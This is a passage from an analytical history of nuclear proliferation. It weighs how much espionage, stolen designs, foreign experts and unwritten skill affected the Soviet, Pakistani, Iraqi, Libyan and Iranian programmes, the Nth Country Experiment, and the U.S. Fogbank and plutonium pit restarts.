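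By the early 1990s, Soviet physicists and intelligence veterans were arguing over credit for the bomb. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* explains that people in Russia had long attributed it entirely to the talent of Soviet physicists and the organisational abilities of the state, before intelligence veterans began to claim a large share of the credit. Khariton and Smirnov (1993), in *The Khariton version*, rejected the claim that the spies rather than the physicists were responsible. In a lecture described in *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993), they pointed to Soviet work done before 1941. Their argument shows that the physicists were capable of building a bomb, but not when they would have finished without Fuchs. Khariton seems to have valued the papers, because he set aside his own design to copy the American one.

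Later accounts mostly take a middle position. Zhang, in *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples*, concludes that the Soviet Union could have completed all the research alone, but with more time and resources. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a study based on Russian publications, credits pre-war physics and the state's ability to concentrate resources, as well as the spies. A popular history on the website Weapons and Warfare estimates that Fuchs and Theodore Hall, another spy at Los Alamos, saved the Soviet Union "probably a year to two years". This estimate deserves less weight than Holloway's, which draws on interviews and archives.

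American forecasts provide another rough comparison, since the forecasters did not know how much Moscow had stolen. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes one group of scientists who expected a Soviet bomb in about 1951. Arthur Compton, who had directed wartime research on plutonium, said in 1948 that the Soviet Union would need until at least 1952 and that 1970 would not surprise him. American intelligence analysts suggested in October 1946 that it would produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953, although a CIA history notes that they had very little evidence. If these forecasts show how long the programme would have taken without spies, espionage saved the Soviet Union between one and four years. But the forecasters may also have predicted too late a date because they underestimated Soviet industry or did not foresee how much Stalin would spend.

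Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb for 1947. The first Soviet test, in 1949, shocked Washington by coming so early, but it was about two years behind his schedule. Like the founders of Los Alamos, he had underestimated how much practical work there would be.

A reasonable estimate is that spying saved the Soviet Union one to three years, though both ends of that range are quite uncertain. Drawings of the bomb probably account for less of this than one might think, because the bomb could not be ready before its plutonium. For comparison, Soviet scientists searching Germany in 1945 found 100 tons of uranium oxide, and Kurchatov estimated that this find alone saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

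### Knowing that it can be done

The most important knowledge that took no skill to pass on was that a nuclear bomb works, and the United States revealed this to everyone at Hiroshima. Before August 1945, the Soviet, French and German governments were not convinced that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. The Soviet leadership had known about the American project for years through its spies, yet it kept its own effort small until after Hiroshima. So an estimate of what the Soviet Union would have done without spies should still assume it knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible.

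Britain's successful test in 1952 also helped persuade the French that a country that was not a superpower could build a bomb, and China's in 1964 encouraged developing countries to think the same. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare this to a child learning to ride a bicycle. Seeing an older sister ride does not teach the child how, but it may stop the child from concluding after a few falls that riding is impossible.

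Knowing which routes succeeded also saves effort. The Smyth Report, an official American history published in 1945, disclosed that the Manhattan Project had produced both plutonium and enriched uranium. Because the Soviet Union knew that plutonium worked, it could concentrate on that at first while continuing uranium enrichment at a slower pace. Holloway says that if enriched uranium had been ready sooner, the first Soviet bomb would have used it.

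Fuchs gave the Soviet team a more specific warning about plutonium. In 1944 Los Alamos had to abandon its planned design for a plutonium weapon after discovering that plutonium made in reactors had a property that made the design unworkable. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, came close to resigning. The Soviet team learned of the problem from Fuchs before it had any plutonium to test. This is the most valuable kind of explicit knowledge to steal, because a few sentences can convey what took the original laboratory months of work to learn.

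### First tests and hydrogen bombs

None of the other countries' first tests seems to have failed, which is surprising if so much depends on experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi heard rumours of a failed Indian test before the successful one in 1974. A well-informed source told them that the rumours were false, though the programme had met a serious problem.

Part of the explanation is that a full nuclear test comes at the end of a long series of smaller ones. Fissile material was so expensive that programmes had good reason to practise without it first. Los Alamos used more than 20,000 explosive castings in trials over eighteen months and rejected many others as too poor to use. Soviet scientists had another reason to be careful, because they feared for their lives if the test failed. According to one story, Beria had a list of the punishments each of them would receive. Holloway doubts that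 the list existed but thinks the story reflects how the scientists saw their situation.

The successful first tests show that capable beginners could gain enough skill from their own trials, without an experienced designer to guide them. Their success does not mean the work was easy. This fits the weak thesis, that missing skill slows a programme, but not the strong one.

Later programmes usually developed the hydrogen bomb faster than the United States did, contrary to what the first prediction would suggest. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test. The Soviet Union took four years, Britain five, China three and France eight.

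The Soviet figure somewhat overstates Soviet speed. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) describes the 1953 device as a large boosted fission bomb, in which fusion increases the power of a mainly fission explosion. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb of the American type in November 1955, a little over six years after its first atomic test. The United States took only about a year longer.

Stolen papers do not explain very well how quickly the Soviet Union developed a hydrogen bomb. In 1948 Fuchs sent Moscow an account of American ideas about the hydrogen bomb as they stood in 1946. The Soviet leadership set up two groups and gave the papers to only one of them. Andrei Sakharov, in the group without them, came up with the design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953. According to The New York Review of Books, the ideas Fuchs had reported turned out to be misleading, and the Americans had to abandon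 them.

Experts have disagreed about whether the material later helped the Soviets build a hydrogen bomb. Physics Today's *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* recounts that the physicist Hans Bethe thought it irrelevant at best and misleading at worst. Teller replied that the abandoned American design was closer to the successful one than Bethe believed, and that Fuchs had worked on ideas that later proved crucial. The article argues that Soviet scientists' experience with their own 1953 design was very important in leading them to their later one. Either way, a thief who copies unfinished research also copies its mistakes, and may lack the experience to recognise them.

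Knowing that the task was feasible probably helped more. Serious doubts about early hydrogen bomb designs had delayed the Americans, and later programmes did not have to share them. Before the 1955 test, Soviet project leaders wrote to the government that they did not know whether the United States had used the same principle, but they thought it probably had because the American explosions were so powerful.

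MacKenzie and Spinardi think the speed of these programmes supports their interviewees' greater confidence in explicit knowledge for the fusion stage. But by then each country also had a working weapons laboratory whose staff had built and tested bombs together. The programmes may have moved faster partly because the staff had already acquired the skills needed for a first bomb.

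## Pakistan, Iraq, Libya and Iran: programmes that acquired designs and equipment

The Soviet physicists who received Klaus Fuchs's papers could have built a bomb without them, though more slowly. Pakistan, Iraq, Libya and Iran had less industry and fewer trained people than the Soviet Union, and they sought machine parts and engineers abroad as well as drawings. Most of what they acquired was for making fissile material. All four worked on the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates the uranium a bomb needs from the much more common kind. Their histories are therefore better evidence about the skill needed to produce fissile material than about the skill needed to design a weapon.

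### Pakistan

In 1975 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor, stole design drawings and information about suppliers for his country's weapons programme. In his chapter of Sokolski's 2014 collection *Moving Beyond Pretense*, R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argues that the drawings probably slowed Pakistan down, although people often credit the theft with giving it the bomb.

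Pakistan already had its own centrifuge programme. Khan's drawings were for an advanced machine, far more complex than most beginners attempt, and they lacked manufacturing specifications that would have hinted at how hard the machine was to make. The Pakistanis had to compromise so often that they lost the advantages of the advanced design. Their finished machine performed worse than the machines that countries usually develop on their own. Kemp bases this account on histories of the programme and statements by its former head and its chief scientist.

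Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, reaches the same conclusion in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. He points out that the European consortium Urenco had abandoned this design before Khan stole it. The plans did not explain why the designers had preferred one material or tolerance to another. When Pakistan gave up its own simpler machine for Khan's, it had to change all its enrichment plans. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the Pakistani design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for simpler machines that countries developed themselves.

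That comparison probably exaggerates the harm. Many of the countries behind the two-year average were richer and more industrialised than Pakistan, so Pakistan might have needed longer than two years whatever it tried to build. Khan's information about suppliers also let Pakistan buy some of what it could not make. The programme eventually succeeded, and its centrifuges enriched the uranium for Pakistan's first bomb.

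Khan went home along with his drawings, so Pakistan's case is not purely one of documents without people. But he was a metallurgist, and he could not bring the knowledge of the colleagues who had designed the centrifuge or learned to assemble it.

Pakistan reportedly also acquired a bomb design. Dennis cites news reports that China supplied blueprints in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two bombs. Officials have said Pakistan still took years to master the design, and Dennis thinks China's help made very little difference to its speed. If the reports are right, this is better evidence than the Soviet case, because Pakistan did not have to wait for fissile material. The delay would suggest either that Pakistan lacked skill or that its government was in no hurry. However, the reports of China's help rely on Khan's own accounts, and Dennis gives no dates for what Pakistan's engineers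 did next.

### Iraq

According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, Iraq's well-funded programme had bought equipment and searched the published literature thoroughly, but was still short of skilled staff in 1991, when defeat in the Gulf War brought in international inspectors.

One of Iraq's methods of enriching uranium used calutrons, machines that E. O. Lawrence had developed for the Manhattan Project and that other countries had long since replaced. Dennis thinks Western intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's level of skill because they expected it to start with other countries' latest methods rather than repeat the work of the 1940s. He thinks Iraq might eventually have built a bomb, but could never have built many while it depended on calutrons. Calutrons were a sensible choice for a programme with a good library and few experienced engineers, because the method was old and well documented.

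Iraq also had a secret centrifuge programme, and a technical report published in 1960 helped its scientists, according to Carrigan. The programme's leaders realised early on that Iraqi workshops could not make the parts of a modern Western centrifuge accurately enough. They wanted a small group of working machines fairly quickly, so they planned to get help from abroad, according to a case study in *Preventing Illegal Exports*.

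The Iraqis found experienced German engineers. Kemp believes that foreign help gave only two countries, Iraq and South Africa, a useful centrifuge capability sooner, and in both cases the helpers were Germans who knew the work. He warns that competent consultants can speed up a programme, especially if they give hands-on guidance and well-annotated documents. His evidence here fits the tacit-knowledge argument well, since Khan's drawings seem to have held Pakistan back, while people with practical experience helped Iraq.

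War and inspections stopped Iraq's programme before it produced a bomb, and nobody knows how much longer it would have needed. Its failure is therefore not reliable evidence of what its staff could not do.

### Libya

Khan later sold his stolen technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, and offered it to several other countries. Libya received designs and centrifuge parts but used little of this before it gave up its weapons programme in 2003.

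According to Dennis, Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing weapons, including the means to machine the fissile material. It is unclear who in Libya could have operated it. Libya's ruler, Muammar Qadhafi, had already bought sophisticated Western weapons that nobody in his armed forces could use. Even if Khan had delivered everything, Libya would have depended on him for all the skills needed to assemble a bomb.

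Khan later said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". He had an obvious motive for saying this, since it made his sales look less dangerous. The goods were also poor. Montgomery describes incomplete plans and used or broken parts for a weak centrifuge, supplied with no quality control.

Libya may not have wanted a bomb very badly either. Montgomery suggests that the programme was perhaps as much a bargaining chip as anything else, and Libya did give it up in return for sanctions relief and better relations with the West. A programme with weak commitment and broken parts would probably have failed even with good engineers. Libya's case therefore shows that a country can own designs and equipment without being able to use them, but it does not show that tacit knowledge was what Libya lacked most.

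Khan also supplied North Korea, which chose a better Pakistani design than Libya and Iran had and quickly moved to making the parts itself, probably by 2009. Since all three countries had the same supplier, the difference in their results was largely due to the countries themselves. But North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not make that test happen sooner.

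Buying equipment from Khan also made a programme easier to find. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that he was shipping equipment to Libya. The two governments tracked one shipment of parts from the factory, which allowed them to have the German-owned ship carrying it, the *BBC China*, intercepted in 2003. By contrast, the Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it only some 34 years later, when the Russians disclosed it.

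### Iran

Iran began with the same troublesome centrifuge design as Pakistan and Libya. According to Carrigan, its engineers had all the materials they needed, but a significant number of their machines became unbalanced and destroyed themselves. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said they "turned to powder". The engineers eventually traced the fault to a small habit of the technicians who assembled the parts.

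This missing detail was much like the wire in Collins's laser, but the Iranians worked it out by trial and error, losing some centrifuges and probably a few weeks. A long series of such details might have delayed them for years, and Iran could not test its first centrifuge of a new design until 2009, although it knew that the original was poor.

Iran had 19,000 centrifuges by 2014, according to Jenkins's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. It had learned to make and run a difficult machine on a large scale, which is hard to reconcile with the strong thesis. Missing skill also cannot account for all of the delay, because other governments restricted Iran's purchases and saboteurs attacked its enrichment plant with the Stuxnet computer worm. According to Montgomery, knowledge of the equipment in Khan's network helped the saboteurs.

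For work on the weapon itself, Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist, Vyacheslav Danilenko, to teach its engineers to make specialised electronics for setting off a bomb. Dennis infers this from a November 2011 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and from commentary on it. He regards it as an attempt to buy tacit knowledge, but he had no access to classified material and presents the case as a test of his ideas rather than proof of them. He also thinks Iran might have managed this part of the work alone, though without a nuclear test it would not have known whether the weapon worked.

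Hiring a foreign weapons scientist would be unusual. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would leave for countries that wanted a bomb, so they funded programmes to keep the scientists employed at home. Carrigan reports that these programmes made slow progress, but the mass departure never happened. Meanwhile, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites by 2003. She thinks governments watched for experts leaving Russia but gave too little attention to the students who went there to train.

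Other governments have also tried to remove the people who hold the knowledge. In 2013 Dennis called reported efforts to target Iran's leading nuclear scientists a possible "ominous extension" of attempts to slow its programme. In June 2025 Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists during an air campaign that also struck enrichment plants.

Killing scientists can delay a programme only if they know things their colleagues cannot quickly learn from files or from one another. Kemp had argued in Sokolski's collection that bombing is unlikely to end a largely home-grown programme unless it also kills most of the engineers who know how to rebuild. In Iran, so many people have worked on centrifuges that this would be very difficult. The killings might do more damage to work on the weapon itself if only a small group had done that work. Israel's choice of targets is evidence of what its government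 believed about Iranian know-how, but not evidence that the belief was correct. Because Israel attacked people and buildings in the same campaign, it will be hard to tell how much of any later delay came from the deaths.

### Bad management and weak states

A different explanation for the slowness of these programmes is that their governments ran them badly. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, emphasises political interference and poor management in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Unclear Physics* (2016), attributes the failures of Iraq and Libya to the limited capacity of their states. Montgomery, who draws on both, reports that countries under highly personal rule, except military regimes, seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than others but succeed less often.

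Pakistan partly fits this explanation. Its plutonium and uranium programmes competed in ways that harmed both, and the government had little or no oversight of Khan. Better managers might have asked whether his stolen machine suited Pakistani factories before they abandoned their own machine.

Bad management and missing skill both slow a programme, so delay is not enough to tell them apart. The effect of outside experts is better evidence, because a few experienced engineers should noticeably help a programme that mainly lacks skill, whereas a badly run one may waste them. The German engineers seem to have helped in Iraq, which suggests that lack of skill was a constraint there. In Libya, the evidence points more towards how the state ran the programme, because it is unclear who could have learned from an adviser.

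The two explanations overlap, because a badly run organisation may not keep people together long enough to learn from one another, or let them admit mistakes. But the Soviet copy succeeded despite political pressure, so strong physics and almost unlimited resources may matter more than whether a ruler interferes.

The effects of bombing depended on what a country could rebuild. In 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and Kemp thinks the attack strengthened Iraq's ambitions and pushed it towards centrifuges, which foreign intelligence missed. Syria's programme ended after Israel bombed its reactor in 2007. North Korea was believed to have supplied that reactor, and Syria could not build another alone. Both cases suggest that buying a finished plant leaves a country without the skill to replace it. Syria may also have given up because its leaders feared another attack.

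### Does foreign help speed up a programme?

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, used statistics to compare countries that had received what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance with similar countries that had not. Such assistance includes help with enriching uranium, extracting plutonium from reactor fuel or designing a weapon. He found that the recipients were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, as were countries with greater industrial capacity of their own.

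Montgomery, citing Kroenig, counts at least fourteen transfers of this kind between 1958 and 2002, but thinks they achieved little. He argues that the countries that seek help are often those least able to use it, and that help can leave a programme worse off by diverting it from a method it could have mastered. Khan's network is his main example because it looked so likely to succeed. He concludes that the spread of the network's centrifuges slowed proliferation, since the machines were hard to copy and the trade in parts exposed the buyers.

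The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Kroenig asked whether countries that received help acquired nuclear weapons more often, while Montgomery examined how the help affected their progress. A country that accepts a foreign design, is delayed several years by it and eventually builds a bomb would support both findings.

Both approaches also have trouble establishing what would have happened without the help. Suppliers may prefer partners that are already determined and capable, in which case some of Kroenig's recipients would have succeeded anyway. With only about fourteen transfers, statistical controls can only partly correct for this. Conversely, if weak programmes are the ones that ask for help, the slow progress that Montgomery attributes to the help may instead be due to their weakness.

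### Kemp's case that the skill is easy to acquire

Besides his point about Khan's drawings, Kemp (2014) raises the much broader objection in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly any country can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or any goods that export controls can block. If he is right, unwritten skill is a weak barrier to one of the hardest parts of a weapons programme.

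He studied the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries. MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview with him, puts the number of programmes at 21 and adds that the researchers spoke to technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Of the 20 countries that succeeded, 17 started with small, simple machines. Fourteen developed these enough to make weapons without foreign help, though Jenkins, summarising the journal article, gives the number as thirteen.

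Those independent programmes were quick. Where Kemp knew the dates, they took 25 months on average to develop a machine ready for mass production, with a typical spread of 11 months either way. Most of this work dates from the 1960s and 1970s, and a programme today would have better machine tools, desktop computers and far more published information.

According to Kemp's chapter, the American and British programmes of 1960 never had more than 15 technical staff each. Their engineers had modest educations and almost no relevant experience, and they worked with the kind of equipment found in a college machine shop. Both programmes had a design suitable for mass production in about 15 months. Australia's programme was the slowest, at almost six years, but it began with three people and never had more than six.

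Kemp considers production a larger but easier job. The British hired unskilled workers, whom he calls "milkmen", to make parts on an assembly line. He estimates that half a dozen suitably trained engineers and a somewhat larger group of trainable labourers would be enough. He thinks a small engineering firm could manage this, but a loosely organised terrorist group could not.

These figures fit poorly with MacKenzie and Spinardi's prediction that re-creation is difficult. The Soviet Union needed captured German and Austrian scientists, working alongside its own, to perfect the basic machine by 1953. Several later teams did so in a year or two with a handful of engineers.

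When the Soviet Union sent the captured scientists home in 1956, they remembered the principles of the centrifuge design. Within a year West Germany had hired two of them to build centrifuges, American intelligence had interviewed one, and Dutch designers had learned the basic ideas from another in a long conversation at a conference. In 1958 the United States commissioned one of the scientists to reproduce the Soviet machine. He described the work in reports that the U.S. government had released to the public by 1960, and Kemp believes that almost all the new programmes of the next two decades started from those reports.

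The knowledge first moved with people, as the tacit-knowledge argument would suggest. Then a man who had built the machine wrote down enough for others to follow. Much of what the newcomers lacked was what Collins calls relational knowledge. Countries that used Khan's secret drawings of an advanced machine did badly, even though others had done well with the builder's public reports on a simple one.

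### How far does Kemp's argument reach?

Kemp's sample includes only countries that succeeded, so it shows that small teams have built centrifuges, but not how many would fail if more countries tried. He gives detailed team sizes only for the United States, Britain and Australia, where teams could draw on strong engineering industries even if the engineers were new to centrifuges.

Both 15-month programmes also had outside help. The United States had brought in a veteran of the Soviet programme two years earlier, and in 1960 it deliberately passed the technology to Britain. Kemp mentions no such help for Australia, which took four times as long. Australia's team was also much smaller, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to working alone.

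American officials at the time were less confident about poorer countries. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes an estimate that non-industrial countries with little technology, such as Cuba or Egypt, would need about eight years and help from a more advanced country, and would find it difficult to keep a plant completely secret. The forecast predates most of the programmes Kemp studied, and manufacturing has improved enormously since, but "nearly any country" still includes many that have never tried.

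Iran's experience also casts doubt on Kemp's view that production is easy, because its engineers lost machines as a result of how technicians assembled them. Kemp could reply that Iran had chosen the harder design and that finding the fault took only weeks.

Kemp accepts two important limits to his argument. In the MIT News interview, he said that a country must still know how to run a research and development programme, and that political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. This is close to Braut-Hegghammer's view. Kemp also accepts that export controls can slow a programme. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA who is sympathetic to Kemp's argument, notes that controls force countries to develop the technology themselves and spend time solving the problems that arise. Controls can also keep high-performance machines out of reach.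 This is a version of the weak thesis, in which the delay for a simple centrifuge may be a couple of years.

The objection also covers only uranium enrichment. A country with enriched uranium still has to design and make a weapon, and Kemp's figures do not measure how long that takes.

His evidence shows that many countries without nuclear weapons have never tested whether they have the skill to make them, so the small number of countries with the bomb doesn't show that tacit knowledge is important. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but never built nuclear weapons. Kemp thinks that most countries in their position were satisfied with being able to build a bomb, and valued their economic and political ties more than a weapon they did not need. Jenkins attributes much of this restraint to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have agreed not to acquire nuclear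 weapons.

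## Livermore, the Nth Country Experiment and Fogbank: three tests inside the United States

In the histories of national weapons programs, it is hard to separate skill in designing a weapon from the time needed to produce fissile material. The American laboratories have had that material since 1945, so their failures and successes are easier to interpret.

### Livermore's first two tests

The U.S. government founded Livermore in 1952, partly because Edward Teller and his allies thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The new laboratory had formal access to Los Alamos's records and to the national stock of fissile material. It tested its first two devices in Nevada in the spring of 1953. Both released only a small fraction of the expected energy, and the first left much of its steel tower standing.

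This is to be expected if MacKenzie and Spinardi are right. Teller had worked at Los Alamos during the war, but most of Livermore's physicists were young and had never designed a weapon. They had the documents and the material but very little of the judgement that designers later described to interviewers.

However, Livermore chose designs that Los Alamos had never tested, because it needed to justify the existence of a second laboratory. Experienced designers fail with new ideas too, so we cannot tell from two tests how much of the trouble came from inexperience and how much from the risks Livermore took. The two causes may also overlap, because a more experienced group might have started with something safer. The case would be much stronger if Livermore had failed to build a working copy of an existing Los Alamos weapon from the drawings.

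Livermore also recovered fairly quickly. It had successful tests by 1955 and went on to design the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. Within a few years, its staff had acquired most of what they lacked in 1953, but they did so by testing real weapons with material that somebody else had produced, which few new nuclear states could do.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In May 1964, a few months before China's first nuclear test, Livermore began an experiment to test whether a country with good physicists but no secret information could design a bomb. Analysts at the time spoke of the "Nth country problem" because they did not know how many more countries would get nuclear weapons, or which. Most public information about the experiment comes from records collected by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents.

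Livermore chose two physicists who had just finished their PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular job at the laboratory. Their task was to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, one that would let a small nation change its position in foreign affairs by building a few of them. The physicists could use only published sources and had to avoid all contact with classified information, although they worked inside a weapons laboratory.

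A committee of laboratory staff supervised them, and they could communicate with it only in writing. James Frank, the veteran Livermore designer who edited the final report, said this was to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The precaution was sensible, because Collins's laser builders had learned a great deal from conversations with people who did not realise what they were giving away.

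The physicists still had some expert help despite the rule. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), when they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. A real Nth country would have had to run the tests itself and might have done them badly. It would also have had no experienced designers to tell it what to expect.

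Livermore had planned for the work to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished a draft report in December 1966, and a "hypothetical test" of their design ended the experiment in April 1967. Because the physicists worked part-time, their work totaled about three person-years.

The participants in the Nth Country Experiment said they could have produced a uranium weapon of the Hiroshima type much sooner, but chose a plutonium weapon because it was more efficient, had more potential for development and was a more appealing problem. In a critique of the experiment, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain pointed out that this was a logical choice for a scientist, but that a government might care more about quick results. The experiment's figure of three person-years may therefore overstate the work needed to design the simplest kind of weapon.

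### The verdict and the redactions

Before telling Dobson and Selden whether they had succeeded, the laboratory sent them to brief officials at the CIA, the State Department, Los Alamos and elsewhere. After their last briefing at Livermore, Frank told them that their weapon "would have made a pretty impressive bang". Its power would have been of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb's, and it was too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft.

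Outsiders cannot check this verdict. The Department of Energy has withheld the report's main conclusions, most of the pages on the design, the bibliography and the chronology of the work. It cut even more from a second report on the briefings, and the National Security Archive has appealed. Frank said at the time that the only two unclassified facts about the experiment were that the physicists had used only unclassified sources and that they had succeeded.

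The physicists recorded "possible security leak[s]" they had noticed at the laboratory and in print, but the reviewers redacted the details. If those leaks were important, the experiment was a less pure test of public information than intended.

Somebody at the briefings asked whether any three physicists could have done this. Frank thought not, because Livermore selected its physicists strictly and he put these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. But that quarter includes a lot of people, and a government that seriously wanted a bomb could probably find three of similar ability. The physicists also knew, like everyone who worked on a bomb after 1945, that one was possible, and they had twenty years of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors.

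The experiment is strong evidence against relying on the secrecy of basic designs. If three able newcomers can produce a credible design from library research in three person-years, stolen drawings of a similar weapon cannot save much more design work than that. They may still give the thieves much more confidence that the weapon will work, because its owners have usually tested it. The experiment gives a different reason from MacKenzie and Spinardi's for doubting the value of stolen designs, namely that a good physicist can work out much of what they contain.

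### What nobody built

Nobody in the Nth Country Experiment built the weapon or any part of it, so Nautilus goes too far when it concludes that the experiment showed the limiting factor was access to fissile material rather than scientific know-how.

The physicists assumed that their imaginary country already had a laboratory, explosives plants, workshops for making the parts and a test site. An appendix to their report listed plutonium production as the major expense, at an estimated $60 million for the plants and about $10 million a year to run them, including the salaries of several hundred people. The design work, at three person-years, was a much smaller effort.

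Dobson and Selden's report apparently contained enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make the device. But the American factories of the 1980s also had full drawings, and they still kept asking Livermore's designers for help. A large, simple bomb might have caused them fewer problems than the modern warheads they were making.

Livermore's failures in 1953 are another reason for caution. The laboratory's staff presumably thought those designs would work too, and the designs might well have passed a hypothetical test. Dobson and Selden believed their final design was credible without a real test, but they wrote that they saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing".

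Frank still thought skill mattered after the experiment. In his introduction to the briefings, he mentioned the popular post-war belief that the secret of the bomb could go to another country "on a few pieces of paper". He accepted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but said most technical people would think understanding much harder to transfer.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. The United States made it in the 1980s, stopped in the 1990s and dismantled the factory except for a small pilot plant. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons complex, needed more Fogbank when it began to refurbish the W76 in 2000.

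NNSA could not simply start making Fogbank again, because it had kept few records of the process and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. These findings come from *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

NNSA recognised the danger early and made a reasonable plan. It would build the new factory two years before it needed full production, so staff had time to relearn the process. Meanwhile, they would practise in the pilot plant, and others would look for a substitute that was easier to make.

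None of this went as planned:

- The factory started about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility at its site in Tennessee for 30 years, and NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied.
- NNSA moved money away from the pilot plant in 2003 and restored some of it in 2004. Staff there found that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the product, but they did less of this work than NNSA had intended.
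- NNSA dropped the substitute because it was confident that it could make Fogbank, having done so before. The Navy also preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests.

NNSA had warned in its review of an earlier refurbishment that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. It made Fogbank a priority for the laboratories and factories in an effort called "Code Blue", but the first refurbished warhead still came out a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on solving the production problems and $23 million on developing a substitute after all. The other $24 million kept the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited.

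### How much of the Fogbank delay was lost skill?

Lost knowledge explains less of the Fogbank delay than the story suggests. GAO noted that the factory started a year late, which almost exactly matched the delay in the whole programme, and thought that better management might have avoided the problem. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington, argued from GAO's findings that poor planning contributed at least as much as the loss of trained staff.

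NNSA had allowed two years to relearn the process. The factory started in about the spring of 2006, and NNSA later said it had been making Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008. Relearning therefore took about as long as NNSA had expected, and the overrun came mainly from starting late. The two years are a better measure than the overrun of the delay caused by the lost skill, though even an experienced team would have needed some of that time to get a new factory working.

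The cost overrun was also small, at a little over 2 per cent of NNSA's 2008 estimate of $2.9 billion for the whole W76 programme.

In official answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied ever losing the recipe and said it had met the usual difficulties of starting production of a complex material. It conceded that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. NNSA wanted to reassure Congress, but its answer is compatible with GAO's account, since an organisation can keep a recipe and still be unable to follow it.

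Los Alamos gave its own account in a 2009 article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* sums up the explanation as "It's the impurity, stupid!" The old material had apparently worked partly because of an impurity that its makers had not deliberately added.

This problem differs from missing records because the makers did not know that the detail mattered, so they could not have written it down or told a new team about it. Collins had noticed the same thing among experimental physicists. A thief who took every document and hired every expert would still have missed the detail. Once modern scientists had found the cause, however, they could put it into words in an article, and a future factory can presumably control it deliberately.

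Supporters of new warheads cited Fogbank as proof that the United States could not keep refurbishing old ones, while Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which wants eventual disarmament, concluded that the existing programmes needed only to give the problem some emphasis.

### Learning to make plutonium pits again

The United States has spent much longer trying to recover its ability to make pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. The Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made thousands of them before operations there ended in 1989, and in 1996 the Department of Energy told Los Alamos to work out how to make them again.

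Unlike the makers of Fogbank, Rocky Flats left excellent records. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of notebooks, reports, procedures and drawings in a vault in Denver. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says in its magazine that the plant documented every process in detail and that these records still help staff make better decisions.

The laboratories had also tried to preserve the knowledge of their designers and engineers. The Los Angeles Times (1995) described an archive that scientists in New Mexico and California were compiling because they feared their skills were quickly disappearing.

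Los Alamos still needed help from people who had made pits before. In the laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2003), Vann Bynum, a senior manager, wrote that staff had done "extensive detective work" to understand "both the art and the science" of making pits. They reverse-engineered machines that were no longer made and brought people out of retirement to learn how they had done the job. They also discovered that a fault in the old plant had been improving the product. As with Fogbank, the original workers had relied on something that looked like a defect, which a careful engineer building a new plant would have removed.

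Bynum expected the first pit of the required quality within three months, about seven years after the Department of Energy assigned the work. Los Alamos had plutonium, the design and access to people who had done the work before. But the project started fairly small, and the seven years also included installing equipment and devising ways to certify the pits without a nuclear test. Bynum also had reason to stress the difficulty, because he was celebrating his own staff's achievement.

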